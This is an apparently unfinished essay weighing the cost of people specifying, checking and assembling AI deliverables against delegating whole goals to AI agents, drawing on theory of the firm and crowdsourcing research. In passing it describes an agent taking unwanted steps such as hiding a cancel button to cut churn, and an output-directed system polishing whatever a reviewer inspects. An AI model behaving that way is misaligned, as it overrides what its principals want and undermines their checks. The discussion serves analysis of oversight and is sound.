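# The cost of keeping people splitting, checking and assembling AI work

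## Two ways to use AI in a firm, and what the theory of the firm says about them

A firm can use an AI system in two ways. Its people can split a goal into pieces, have the system produce each one, check the results and put them together. Or they can give the system the whole goal and let it handle those steps itself. Splitting the work takes more human time, while handing over the whole goal gives up more control, so the choice is partly a matter of cost. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1930s, when they began to ask why a business buys some of what it needs from outsiders and hires employees for the rest.

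Suppose a company sells accounting software by monthly subscription and wants fewer customers to leave. Under the first arrangement, a manager asks an AI system to analyze last year's cancellations. She reads the analysis, concludes that small businesses are leaving because their first import of invoices went wrong, and asks the AI to draft an offer to those businesses. Someone in marketing edits the draft and sends it. An engineer asks the AI for a change to the import code, reviews it and puts it into the product. At every point a person decides what to ask for next, and nothing reaches a customer until a person has accepted it.

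Under the second arrangement, the manager gives the system access to the customer database, the mailing tool and the code, sets a budget, and tells it to reduce the number of customers who leave. The system chooses what analysis to do, writes and sends offers, changes the code, watches the cancellation figures, and tries something else if they do not improve. The manager looks at the figures at the end of the quarter.

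The analysis, the draft offer and the code change are deliverables, meaning finished pieces of work that one party hands in and another accepts or rejects. A system is output-directed if it aims to produce a deliverable that its judge will find good when it is handed in. It is world-directed if it aims to bring about a state of affairs in the world, here a lower cancellation rate, by whatever steps that takes. Whole-goal delegation means giving a system the goal itself, including the splitting, the intermediate decisions and the assembly. A firm that declines to delegate in this way incurs an integration cost, which is all the human time and delay that go into splitting the goal, specifying the pieces, judging them and assembling them. This cost includes the manager's reading, the engineer's review and the three days the draft offer sits in somebody's inbox, but not the fee for running the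 AI system.

AI safety researchers care which arrangement firms choose. A system that only produces pieces of work for someone to judge need not pursue any outcome in the world, while a system told to lower cancellations may take steps nobody wanted, such as making the cancel button hard to find. Some safety proposals, including Eric Drexler's model of AI as a set of services, rely on the first arrangement. If it costs much more than the second, firms may abandon it whatever its merits, and competition may drive out the firms that keep it.

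### Why firms hire instead of buying

In the usual account of a market economy, prices coordinate production, and workers move to the trades that pay better. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this account fails inside a business, where a workman changes departments because someone orders him to. If prices coordinate so well, it is unclear why anyone organises production by giving orders.

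Coase's explanation was that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of arranging work between parties (finding, specifying, bargaining, checking, enforcing), as opposed to the cost of doing it. A firm avoids some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one. The worker agrees, for pay, to follow the employer's directions "within certain limits", and the contract only has to set those limits.

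Coase gave a further reason, which matters most for AI. The longer the period for which a buyer wants a service, the harder it is to know in advance which of several courses of action the supplier should take. The supplier may not mind much which one the buyer chooses. So the two agree on the service in general terms, and the buyer decides the details later. Coase thought this was far more important for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance.

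The saving has a limit, or one firm would produce everything. As a firm takes on more transactions, the cost of organising each further one tends to rise and its managers make more mistakes in allocating resources, especially when the transactions differ in kind or are far apart. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. New technology can move this limit either way. Coase's example was the telephone, which lowers the cost of both running a distant branch and dealing with a distant supplier, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further.

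Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled the point about later directions. He distinguished a sales contract, which specifies what the seller will do, from an employment contract, which gives the buyer authority to decide that later. He then derived the conditions under which rational parties prefer the employment contract and the limits they would put on the employer's authority.

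Invented numbers show the logic. Next month the software company will need either a repaired import tool or a new pricing page. Today the two look equally likely. The job that turns out to be the useful one is worth $10,000 and the other $2,000. A sales contract signed today has to name the job, so it is worth $6,000 on average. An employment contract lets the manager choose once she knows, and is worth $10,000. The right to decide later is worth the difference, $4,000. In general, if *v*(*x*) is the value of job *x*, that right is worth

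E[max *v*(*x*)] − max E[*v*(*x*)],

the average of the best choice made with knowledge, less the best average available without it. If the worker hardly cares which job comes up, a small premium on the wage will secure the right, and both sides gain. If the worker loathes one of the jobs, the premium may eat up the $4,000, and the parties will do better to put that job outside the employer's authority.

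The company could instead sign nothing today, wait a month, and then buy the job it needs. It would have the same flexibility but would have to negotiate once more. Raith (2023), which generalises Simon's theory, treats a series of such spot contracts, each made when the need arises, as the closest alternative to employment. In the example above, employment is no more flexible than spot contracting, so the case for employment has to rest on the cost of repeatedly making new deals. Ordering deliverables from an AI system one at a time is also a series of spot contracts.

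Oliver Williamson explained why some deals cost much more than others. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on who answers for AI agents' work, lists the elements of his 1985 account: bounded rationality, opportunism, uncertainty and asset specificity. Bounded rationality is limited foresight, which leaves gaps in every contract. Opportunism is a party's readiness to exploit those gaps. Asset specificity means that an investment is worth much more with one partner than with any other. These elements make a deal risky when they occur together. A supplier who spends a year building a connector for one client's billing system has nowhere else to sell it, so the client can then demand a lower price. When contracts cannot remove that risk, bringing both sides into one firm becomes attractive.

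### Deliverables as purchases, delegation as employment

Ordering a deliverable from an AI system resembles buying a piece of work on the market. The buyer describes the work, inspects it, and accepts it or sends it back. How the supplier produced it matters little as long as the inspection is good. Delegating a whole goal resembles employing someone with discretion, because the firm cannot list the tasks in advance and leaves them open. Buying by the piece means paying to specify and complete every transaction. Employing someone with discretion avoids much of that cost, but the person may decide badly or in their own interest, and economists call the resulting loss an agency cost.

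Coase's margin then has a counterpart inside the firm. A firm that minimises cost will keep handing steps over to AI as long as the integration cost saved on the next one exceeds the loss it expects from having nobody specify or judge that step. Most firms should therefore end up between the two arrangements in the example, handing over some stretches of work and keeping others. This is an inference from the theory, and it does not yet show where the margin lies.

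The last part of Coase's article shows why the parallel with employment needs more care than it usually gets. Coase uses the legal test of his day for distinguishing a servant from an independent contractor. A master may tell a servant what work to do and how to do it, while a contractor manages his own work to produce the result he has promised. By that test, an AI system told only to reduce departures looks like a contractor, and one given detailed instructions for each piece of work looks like a servant.

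Delegating a whole goal to an AI system differs from hiring a contractor in two ways. The firm can interrupt and redirect the system at any moment, which a contractor's customer ordinarily cannot do. The customer can also inspect and refuse a contractor's result, such as a roof or a set of accounts. But a cancellation rate changes for many reasons at once, and a manager who dislikes it cannot send it back. The better human counterpart of whole-goal delegation is therefore a manager with a brief, or what the law calls an agent. Coase's legal source distinguished an agent from a servant by the agent's freedom in how he does his job. Coase conceded that no hard line divides these cases and that they may differ only in the degree of direction.

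Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, argued that the economics of transaction costs and opportunism had no good explanation for why employees with that much freedom would use it for the firm's benefit, because it left out authority, identification and coordination. Identification is employees' habit of taking the organisation's aims as their own. If Simon was right, firms can leave decisions to employees partly because employees identify with the firm, which a contract cannot secure. Whether training gives an AI system a working substitute for identification is an open question, and it matters far more when a firm delegates whole goals than when it orders deliverables.

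### Where an AI system is unlike an employee

Two chapters written for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook on transformative AI address these comparisons directly. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats AI agents as market participants that search, negotiate and buy for people and companies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) covers a wider range of topics, including some discussion of what happens inside firms.

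The first difference is that an AI system does not bargain over a wage. As Shahidi and colleagues note, agents get no satisfaction from money. In the numerical example above, the worker wanted a premium for leaving the choice of job open. With an AI system, the firm pays no such premium and keeps the whole $4,000, which seems to favour delegation. The second difference favours keeping the decision with the manager. She can give an AI system new instructions at almost no cost, whether or not she has delegated anything to it, so she can wait to see which job is needed and then order it without negotiating. Both of the classical expenses, the premium for open-ended service and the haggling over each new deal, have largely gone.

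The time people spend writing each instruction and judging each result is one of several transaction costs between human parties, but with AI it makes up nearly all of them. The choice between ordering pieces and delegating the goal therefore depends on this time more than the choice between buying and hiring ever did.

The firm still has to bargain with the company that sells the AI system. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition and cheap copying to hold prices down, but they say prices could rise with the stakes of a transaction if better performance takes more computing power, and that agents supplied by a platform can lock their users in. A firm that has spent a year fitting one vendor's agent to its databases and permissions has made the kind of investment Williamson worried about. It can make that mistake under either arrangement, though an agent that runs a whole goal is likely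 to have more connections to the firm's systems.

AI agents also differ from employees in that a firm can copy them. Software costs next to nothing to duplicate, so Shahidi and colleagues treat the supply of agents as practically unlimited. A firm can run a hundred copies of a good agent, which it can't do with a good analyst, but it then has a hundred analyses and the same few people to read them. Copies also share faults, and Hadfield and Koh warn that when the same agent works throughout a firm, or across many firms, its errors are correlated and do not cancel out. For example, a hundred copies may all send customers the same bad offer on the same morning, while a hundred employees with discretion would make different mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes.

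An AI agent that does not shirk may still need monitoring, because a reward that prevents idleness does not guarantee that the agent works on the right thing. Hadfield and Koh write that most people dislike work, whereas designers can "ostensibly" choose an agent's reward so that it does not slack, which would make monitoring unnecessary. But a page later in the same chapter, they warn that opaque, imperfectly aligned systems may be harder for people to control or work with.

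The remaining difference favours the employee. Hadfield and Koh quote Michael Polanyi's phrase that we "know more than we can tell". They use it to explain why human organisations cannot grow without limit, and contrast this with artificial agents, which can pass information to one another almost instantly. That speed does not help with knowledge that is still in people's heads. Perhaps the sales director of the software company once promised two large clients that they would never receive a promotional email, and nobody wrote it down. The AI system has no record of the promise, but an employee who has worked there for three years has heard about it.

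In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, Bryan (2025) thinks this problem is worse than silence alone. His example is a car manufacturer that uses an agent to source a component. The agent needs to know what the rest of the company is trying to do, and it has to learn some of that from people whose careers depend on its choice. A worker may understate how much the new part would speed up the job, and others will lobby. Human managers face the same behaviour, but they have some experience of who exaggerates.

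Unwritten knowledge causes more trouble when a firm delegates a whole goal to AI than when a person orders a draft and reads it. The person reading the draft supplies that knowledge herself, often without noticing, as when she sees the two clients on the mailing list and removes them. Under whole-goal delegation, someone has to write the knowledge down beforehand, or the system acts without it. Some of the time people spend ordering and reading drafts may look wasted, but it is the firm's only way of getting this knowledge into the work.

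### Cheaper transactions, and the difficulty of saying what is wanted

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could reduce transaction costs by learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance at very low marginal cost. They expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but don't commit to a direction. *Redrawing the AI Map* expects AI to lower the cost of using markets, which would push work out of firms. Hadfield and Koh describe the opposite possibility. In one model, if AI cuts the cost of coordination inside firms, the economy tips suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. The direction depends on which cost falls more, as Coase said of the telephone, and nobody has the measurements that would settle it.

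Most of these savings come from searching and dealing, though, and the software company's manager did little of either. She spent her time deciding what she wanted and recognising it when she saw it. Shahidi and colleagues are much less optimistic about savings here. They separate two ways an agent can end up acting on the wrong preferences. The agent may misread what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) has said, or the principal may be unable to say it fully and consistently. In a draft of September 2025, they add that better models should shrink the first kind of failure, while the second may persist. That seems right, and it means that progress in AI alone will not remove the cost of specification.

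The second kind is more serious when the principal cares about more things. They use housing as an example. A seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know only how to trade one against the other, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light, the age of the building and many other things, and small errors in reporting them add up.

"Reduce departures" is the buyer's problem rather than the seller's, even though it names only one number, because the company also wants to keep its margins, obey consumer law, avoid annoying customers who were never going to leave, and honour the sales director's promise. A manager who orders deliverables doesn't have to write all this out, because she can look at a draft and see that it is wrong. Delegation removes most of these checks, so some of the effort she saves on judging has to go into stating the goal better at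 the start.

Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract. A general instruction, such as to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000, cannot cover every case, just as no contract can. Nor can a designer fully specify the reward that shapes an agent in training. So although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." People fill the gaps in human contracts with shared norms and a sense of what the other side would accept, but Hadfield and Koh consider how to build agents that do this an unsolved problem. Shahidi and colleagues similarly call for agents that know when to act and when to go back to the principal. An agent that asks often uses up some of the human time that delegation was supposed to save.

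Bryan ranks five challenges in deploying an agent. He treats explaining the task and getting the agent to attempt it as the two easiest, and calls them technical problems. He thinks the harder ones are the agent's dealings with other agents and people, its access to information and help, and the permission of partners, customers and regulators. But he compares the alignment problem to ordinary principal-agent economics with transaction costs in "explaining what we want", and then assumes for the sake of argument that this problem is solved. His ranking is therefore a reason to expect slow adoption, but it does not show that explaining takes little work.

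None of these authors has measured how much a firm loses by keeping people in the process. Hadfield and Koh raise the question, and the nearest evidence they cite is a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible result. In fact-checking, each claim is a separate item with an answer that someone can look up. The software company has no such answer to check its agent's decisions against, and each decision changes the customers the agent deals with next.

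## What it costs to split a goal and put the pieces back together

A manager who orders pieces of work from an AI system has to divide the goal at the start and join the results at the end. Both steps take more effort when the pieces depend on each other, because somebody has to describe each dependence when ordering the pieces and check it when they come back.

The manager at the software company first splits the goal into the analysis of cancellations, the offer and the repair to the invoice import. Then she writes a specification for each piece. The specification for the offer states who should receive it, how large a discount it may contain and when it expires. She also has to pass on context, since the system that drafts the offer doesn't have the findings of the analysis unless she supplies them. Once the pieces arrive, she has to reconcile them.

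Suppose all three pieces are good. The analysis found that small businesses, defined as those with fewer than ten employees, were leaving. The mailing tool sorts customers by subscription price, so the offer goes to everyone on the cheapest plan, including some large companies that bought a single licence to try the product. The offer also includes a claim that the import problem is fixed, but the new code handles only two of the four file formats customers use. A reviewer who saw only one of the pieces would accept it, because each meets its specification. The manager can find the mismatches only by comparing the pieces, and then she has to reopen work she has already approved.

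A firm can guess in advance how long it will take to describe a piece and read it. Repair time is much harder to estimate, because repairs come from connections between pieces that nobody noticed when splitting the goal.

### How finely to divide the work

Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of combining specialists usually limits it before the size of the market does. Most paediatricians in a city don't specialise in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the child's care.

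In the model, a product needs a great many tasks, and all of them are necessary. A team of *n* workers shares them equally. As *n* grows, each worker has fewer tasks and can invest more time in learning each one, so output per worker, *B*, rises. The coordination cost per worker, *C*, rises as well. Members of a larger team have more reason to shirk and more chances to hold each other up, and production is more likely to break down because somebody passed on misleading information. Net output per worker is

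*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *H* stands for general knowledge. Unless the market runs out of workers first, the best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

An invented example shows how strongly the coordination cost affects the best team size. If *B* is $100 times the square root of *n* and *C* is $10 times *n*, the best team has 25 members. If the coordination cost doubles to $20 times *n*, the best team has about six, which divides the labour among about a quarter as many people.

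This model fits AI awkwardly, because AI may not gain from specialising. Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical and diverge through practice. A surgeon, for example, is better at surgery than a doctor who operates occasionally. But an AI system that can both write import code and draft an offer does not get better at the code because someone else drafts the offer. They cover this case in passing, noting that if *B* does not depend on *n* while *C* rises with *n*, the efficient team has one member.

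They also expected growing knowledge to increase specialisation, as it has in medicine. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians at the time of writing. One person can hold only a small share of the knowledge used in a modern economy, but an AI model can hold far more of it.

Dividing work among copies of one model can still be practical because copies can work at the same time, narrow tools and instructions sometimes help, and a long job may contain more than a system can keep track of. None of these reasons requires a person to do the dividing. The reason to use a person is that she can then judge the pieces and decide what happens next, a benefit that Becker and Murphy's *B* does not include.

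### Where to make the cuts

Becker and Murphy assume for simplicity that all tasks depend on one another to the same degree, so their model gives the number of pieces but not where to divide the work. One of their examples offers some guidance on this. A historian who studies only a few years becomes more expert on them, but has to coordinate with the historians of the years before and after. This coordination is easier when the periods are longer and more self-contained.

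Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the idea of a self-contained part more exact by calling a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room even out in a few hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms take days to even out, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. In general, each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate behavior.

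The manager wanted her three pieces to be rooms in this sense, so that she could pass only a summary from the analysis to the offer, such as "small businesses leave after a failed import". But the summary was not enough, because the offer also depended on how the analysis had defined a small business. Simon noticed that plans tend to miss such dependencies because an outline has a place for relations among the main parts and inside each part, but none for relations between a detail of one part and a detail of another.

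Where a goal is split matters because the manager's work depends on how many links run between separate orders. The AI system can deal with the links inside an order while it produces the piece. Ten parts that all depend on one another have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links. If the same ten parts form two modules of five joined by a single interface, there are 10 links inside each module and one between them, for a total of 21.

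| How the manager orders the ten parts | Links between orders if all parts depend on one another | Links between orders if there are two modules with one interface |
|---|---|---|
| Ten orders of one part | 45 | 21 |
| Two orders of five parts, one per module where modules exist | 25 | 1 |
| One order for everything | 0 | 0 |

When the work is modular, dividing it into two orders leaves her only one link to reconcile, so handing over the whole goal would save her little more. When every part depends on every other, two orders still leave 25 links, more than half of what she started with, so most of the saving comes only when she stops dividing the work. A firm therefore has more reason to delegate the whole goal when the work is tightly connected. If the work is modular, it can keep a person dividing and assembling it with little extra reconciling.

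She also has to split the work in the right place. If she divides the modular work into two orders of five but puts three parts of one module with two of the other, 12 or 13 links run between the orders instead of one. The count of 21 is correct only if the other 24 links are really absent, because a dependence left out of the plan still exists in the work. Links also differ in weight, and one ambiguous definition can cause more work than twenty file names, so these figures count the places where trouble could arise and don't estimate hours.

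Splitting also reduces the work lost to interruptions, which Simon illustrated with two watchmakers. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption with every part, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

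A fuller calculation gives about half that. If the chance of interruption is *p* per part, a watchmaker handles on average [1/(1 − *p*)^*n* − 1]/*p* parts before fitting *n* in a row without interruption. That is about 2.3 million parts for Tempus and fewer than 1,200 for Hora's 111 subassemblies. An approved deliverable resembles a stable subassembly, because a later mistake need not ruin it. But Hora's subassemblies always fit together, and the parable leaves out the work of designing them. For a manager ordering deliverables, both designing them and making them fit take work.

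### The cost of a boundary

Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, described production as a network in which tasks are the nodes, and transfers of material, energy and information are the links. To design a boundary where a transfer becomes a transaction, the parties have to define what is changing hands, count or measure it, and pay for it. Baldwin called the costs of this work "mundane transaction costs", to distinguish them from the losses through opportunism that interested Williamson.

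She uses a medieval pot hook to illustrate a boundary that takes little effort to trade across. Five people work in a smithy and five in a kitchen, and within each place everybody passes something to everybody else. Only the finished hook passes between the two places, so this is the arrangement with 21 links. The smith and the cook both know what a pot hook is, so they can easily agree on its size and shape, count it and price it. If the cook bought half-forged iron instead, they would have to describe and measure something much harder to define, and each would need to know more of the other's trade.

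Baldwin contrasts this with a company that makes laptops and another that makes their disk drives. Manufacturing is simple to divide because finished drives arrive and workers install them. Design is harder to divide because designers in each company keep needing information from the other. They exchange questions nobody can answer yet and proposals of uncertain value, and leaving out any of these exchanges may greatly reduce the laptop's value. The companies could define, count and pay for only the finished drives, which would keep mundane costs as low as possible. But then either company could exploit the other once the other had committed itself, and the contract would not reward the drive maker for supplying design information.

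With AI, the vendor meters use and bills for it, so the mundane costs are mostly those of defining the piece and measuring its quality. There is also a close parallel to the laptop case: a system that aims only to get its own deliverable accepted has little reason to mention something that matters to the next one, unless the specification requires it. For example, the analysis of cancellations can be excellent and still not mention that the mailing tool defines "small" differently.

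Firms can redesign work so that the boundaries between pieces take less effort to manage. Baldwin calls this modularisation, and it takes effort up front. The software company could fix one definition of a small business, one format for customer lists and a standard way of announcing product changes. Its next ten campaigns would then need shorter specifications and fewer repairs. This is worthwhile for goals that recur. For a goal the company pursues once, designing the boundaries may take longer than repairing the mismatches would have. The company may also not know enough at the start to design them well.

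### Experiments with crowds

Before AI systems were good enough to do it, researchers tried splitting work into small pieces for people to do and having those pieces judged. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Their rule of thumb was that about 30% of results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, corrected a single character. Another replaced one word with ten synonyms in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

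The team responded with a workflow it named find-fix-verify. To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers marked passages that could be shorter, and the software kept any passage that at least a fifth of them had marked. Up to five workers then rewrote each passage, and up to five new workers voted out the bad rewrites. Separating finding from fixing stopped lazy workers from fixing only the easiest problem, and it let the software group edits to the same passage.

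The workflow cut five texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Only $0.48 of that paid for rewriting, while $0.55 paid for finding passages to rewrite and $0.38 for checking the rewrites. The median shortening took 118 seconds of work, but waiting for workers to accept the tasks took 18.5 minutes, more than nine times as long.

Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Checking by vote caught 19 of those but also threw out 15 grammatical sentences. Other errors appeared only during assembly. In a technical text, two workers shortened neighbouring phrases that were meant to be parallel. One cut the explanation in brackets and kept the main phrase, while the other did the reverse. Each edit was reasonable, but the results did not match. More careful workers would have had the same problem, because neither could have known what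 the other would do.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested how well people specify small jobs. Ten students and office staff each wrote instructions for Mechanical Turk workers, based on an example of an input and the desired output. One of the researchers wrote five more sets. On average, 88% of the workers understood the request and made an honest attempt, but only about 71% returned a flawless result. Misunderstandings typically arose when a request contained two requirements. For example, some workers who were asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse found only the picture. These were simple jobs with an example to copy, so the results are an optimistic estimate of how well untrained people can work from short instructions.

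Crowd workflows have since become a template for AI work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) drew on 107 papers to describe how designers can link calls to language models in similar ways. Some of the old problems should shrink with AI. An AI system starts at once, and nobody has to guard against it picking the easiest task to collect a few cents. Mismatched cuts are a different problem, because they arose when each worker had too little information about the other's work. A firm can easily give an AI system that information if somebody has written it down and knows that it matters.

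Shortening a paragraph is also an unusually predictable job. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues used paid experts for design and engineering, and arranged their work as a sequence of modular tasks and handoffs that software could manage. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) later studied how workflow-based teams handled web development. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from adapting the plan once work had begun.

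A related project at Stanford in 2017, flash organisations, recreated much of an ordinary firm to handle open-ended goals. It gave crowd workers roles, teams and a hierarchy, and let them revise both the tasks and the structure as they went.

Ought, a non-profit that worked on AI alignment, ran experiments on harder thinking tasks at about the same time. In one format, programmers each spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed it to somebody who had not seen it. Ought wanted to know whether many short contributions could match the work of one person with plenty of time, because some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on dividing work this way. Its early trials did not settle the question, but they show how handovers use up working time, since each newcomer has to spend part of the ten minutes finding out where the problem stands.

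The software company also needs to change plans. If the manager had written all her specifications on Monday morning, before reading the analysis, the offer would probably have been a discount. Ordering one piece at a time gives her flexibility that a fixed crowd workflow lacks, but she can't order everything at once and come back on Friday, because work stops after each piece until she has read it and reconsidered her plan.

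### Whether a full specification is already the program

Much of the work of splitting a goal and reassembling the pieces lies in writing specifications, and the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that this can't be made easy, at least for software. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all, she argues that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. She is criticizing the hope that engineers will become managers who write specifications and leave the coding to AI agents, a plan that saves work only if specifying a program takes less work than writing it.

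Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for directing coding agents. OpenAI offered it as software that an agent could build from a specification. Gonzalez found that the specification listed database fields one by one, gave the exact formula for the delay before each retry, and included stretches of pseudocode, which is program logic that computers can't run directly. The specification was one sixth as long as the accompanying program. She gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a version in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even after fixes removed the error messages, it made no progress on a test task, which was only to create an empty code repository.

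One failed attempt is weak evidence about what agents can do, particularly in a less common language such as Haskell. Gonzalez replies that an agent which struggles with Haskell does not generalise reliably beyond its training data. That may be so, but a firm can avoid the problem by choosing a common language. Her stronger evidence is YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. YAML has a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most programs that read it do not follow the specification fully.

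*All You Need is Specs?* (2026) describes a contrasting case. Its author released whenwords, a small library that turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library contains no code, only a specification and tests for five functions. The author had tried it in seven programming languages, including Python, Rust and Bash, so one description replaced seven pieces of programming. The functions are small, though, and the tests let an agent check its code without asking anyone.

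The two cases differ in how many of the details somebody has to decide. Symphony's retry delay starts at ten seconds, doubles after each failure and stops growing at five minutes. Nobody could work out those numbers from general knowledge of programming. If they matter, a person has to choose them, and writing them down takes about as long in English as in code. Such details make up most of this kind of work, so Gonzalez is right that a specification saves little.

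Other requirements take much less work to state than to meet. "Return the same items in ascending order" fully describes sorting, but a program that does it quickly on a billion items is long and difficult to write. The software company can hand over the invoice files that failed and ask for code that imports them correctly without breaking any existing test. Stating that requirement takes ten minutes, while finding the fault may take an engineer a week. Similarly, Panchekha observes that a plan for generating a program can be shorter when whoever carries it out may improvise and use knowledge of the field. As AI systems improve, specifications should get shorter still, because they can leave out whatever the system will get right by itself.

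Many real specifications are somewhere in between. In an online discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, one commenter gave the example of the official specification of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It is simpler than the engines that run JavaScript in browsers, but it leaves out some of the hardest parts of building one, such as how to reclaim unused memory. An engine needs those parts, but its users do not care how they work as long as pages run fast. Leaving them out of the specification does save work here, but only if the builder already knows how to make an engine fast.

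The examples that suit specifications best are a poor guide to business goals. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that the well-known successes of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, come from a tiny and unrepresentative niche of systems that are naturally easy to specify. Lowering the cancellation rate is much further from that niche than fixing an import bug, because of everything else the company cares about.

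Gonzalez's argument therefore applies to both of the firm's options, since the manager has to say what the company wants either way. Ordering pieces gives her more to specify. Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who pointed out that dividing labour with an interface also adds to it, because communicating across the interface is extra work. For example, the manager has to specify the format of the customer list that passes from the analysis to the mailing tool. No customer will see this format, and she has to specify it only because she split the work there. If she delegated the whole goal, she wouldn't have to specify the format, even if stating what the company wants took just as long.

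## What it costs to judge each deliverable, and what happens when deliverables queue

Once the pieces come back, somebody has to decide whether each one is good enough. The manager at the software company judges the analysis of cancellations and the draft offer, and an engineer judges the repair to the import code. How long it takes to judge a piece depends on how easy its faults are to spot, which may have little to do with how long the piece took to make. It also depends on how much other work is waiting for the same person.

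### Why quality is costly to measure

Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, used oranges to show that what people can easily measure about a good is rarely what they value in it. A shop can weigh an orange easily and accurately, but the customer wants juice, which the skin hides. The grower usually knows more than the customer and can profit from the difference, so customers put effort into inspecting oranges and sellers put effort into reassuring them, and this effort is a measurement cost.

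Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made a related point in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). A team's output can be easy to measure even when each member's contribution is hard to measure, so somebody has to watch the members work. They also imagined a farmer whose wheat varies subtly with how he grows it. A buyer may find it easier to take over the farm and supervise the growing than to grade the wheat.

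Barzel used this to predict where one firm ends and the next begins. Separate firms trade where output is easy to measure. Steps whose output is hard to measure stay inside one firm, which pays workers for their inputs, mainly their time, and supervises how they use it. He acknowledged that he had only casual evidence for this, such as grocers buying cookies outright but renting shelf space to bakeries for fresh bread.

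A firm that orders pieces of work from an AI system needs a measurable output at every boundary between pieces. When a firm can't measure its own staff's output, it can supervise their inputs instead, but this works less well with AI. A manager who can't follow an analyst's statistics can still see that she spent two weeks with the data and asked sensible questions. An AI system may take only a few minutes to produce an analysis, whether careful or careless. A record of its steps helps, but someone has to spend time reading it.

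Some deliverables take very little work to check. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step by fixed rules, and a person only has to confirm that it proves the statement she wanted. The import repair is nearly as easy to check. The engineer can rerun the invoice files that failed, then run the existing tests, though neither step will show whether the new code will be hard to maintain.

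The analysis of cancellations is much harder to judge. To check whether failed imports drove small businesses away, the manager would have to go back to the records, decide for herself which customers count as small, and repeat the comparison, which would mean redoing most of the analysis. A careful reading would catch a contradiction or an absurd figure, but not a mistake in how the system matched two tables, because the text would read just as well.

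People in this position judge by something they can see instead. In another of Barzel's examples, shoppers who can't taste apples in the shop go by colour, which gives growers a reason to use a fertiliser that makes apples redder without improving their taste. Colour is still some guide to taste, because growers gain less from each extra dose of fertiliser and eventually stop adding it, but it is a worse guide than before. A manager who accepts an analysis because it is well organised and sounds confident is doing the same as the shoppers. An output-directed system will improve whatever she looks at, which can make her job harder even if the system has no goals for the outside world.

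An AI system can supply four versions of an offer for little more than the price of one, so people are also tempted to ask for several. But somebody has to read all four to pick the best. Barzel similarly pointed out that a buyer who wants only the best quarter of the oranges has to inspect about four for each one she buys.

Firms can reduce these costs. In *Standards and the Form of Agreement*, Barzel (2004) predicted that attributes that are cheap to measure and widely useful tend to become standards, and that standards lead firms to rely more on contracts and less on in-house work. The software company's collection of troublesome invoice files could become such a standard, because every future change to the import code has to pass it. There is no equivalent test for a good analysis. In *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, Barzel observed that contractual guarantees need objective,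 verifiable measurements, while people in a long-term relationship can rely on subjective ones. The manager's opinion of an analysis is subjective, and forming it takes her time with each new analysis.

She could also skip the inspection and wait for faults to show up in use. Barzel explained product warranties in this way, since the owner of a new car discovers its defects with almost no extra effort by driving it. The method suits an internal chart that somebody can correct tomorrow, but not an email to 40,000 customers.

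### How long a review should take

A reviewer who can't be certain has to decide when to stop. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, offer a model that helps with this. An AI system produces a draft at negligible human cost, and a person then spends *r* hours reviewing it. The chance that an error escapes is

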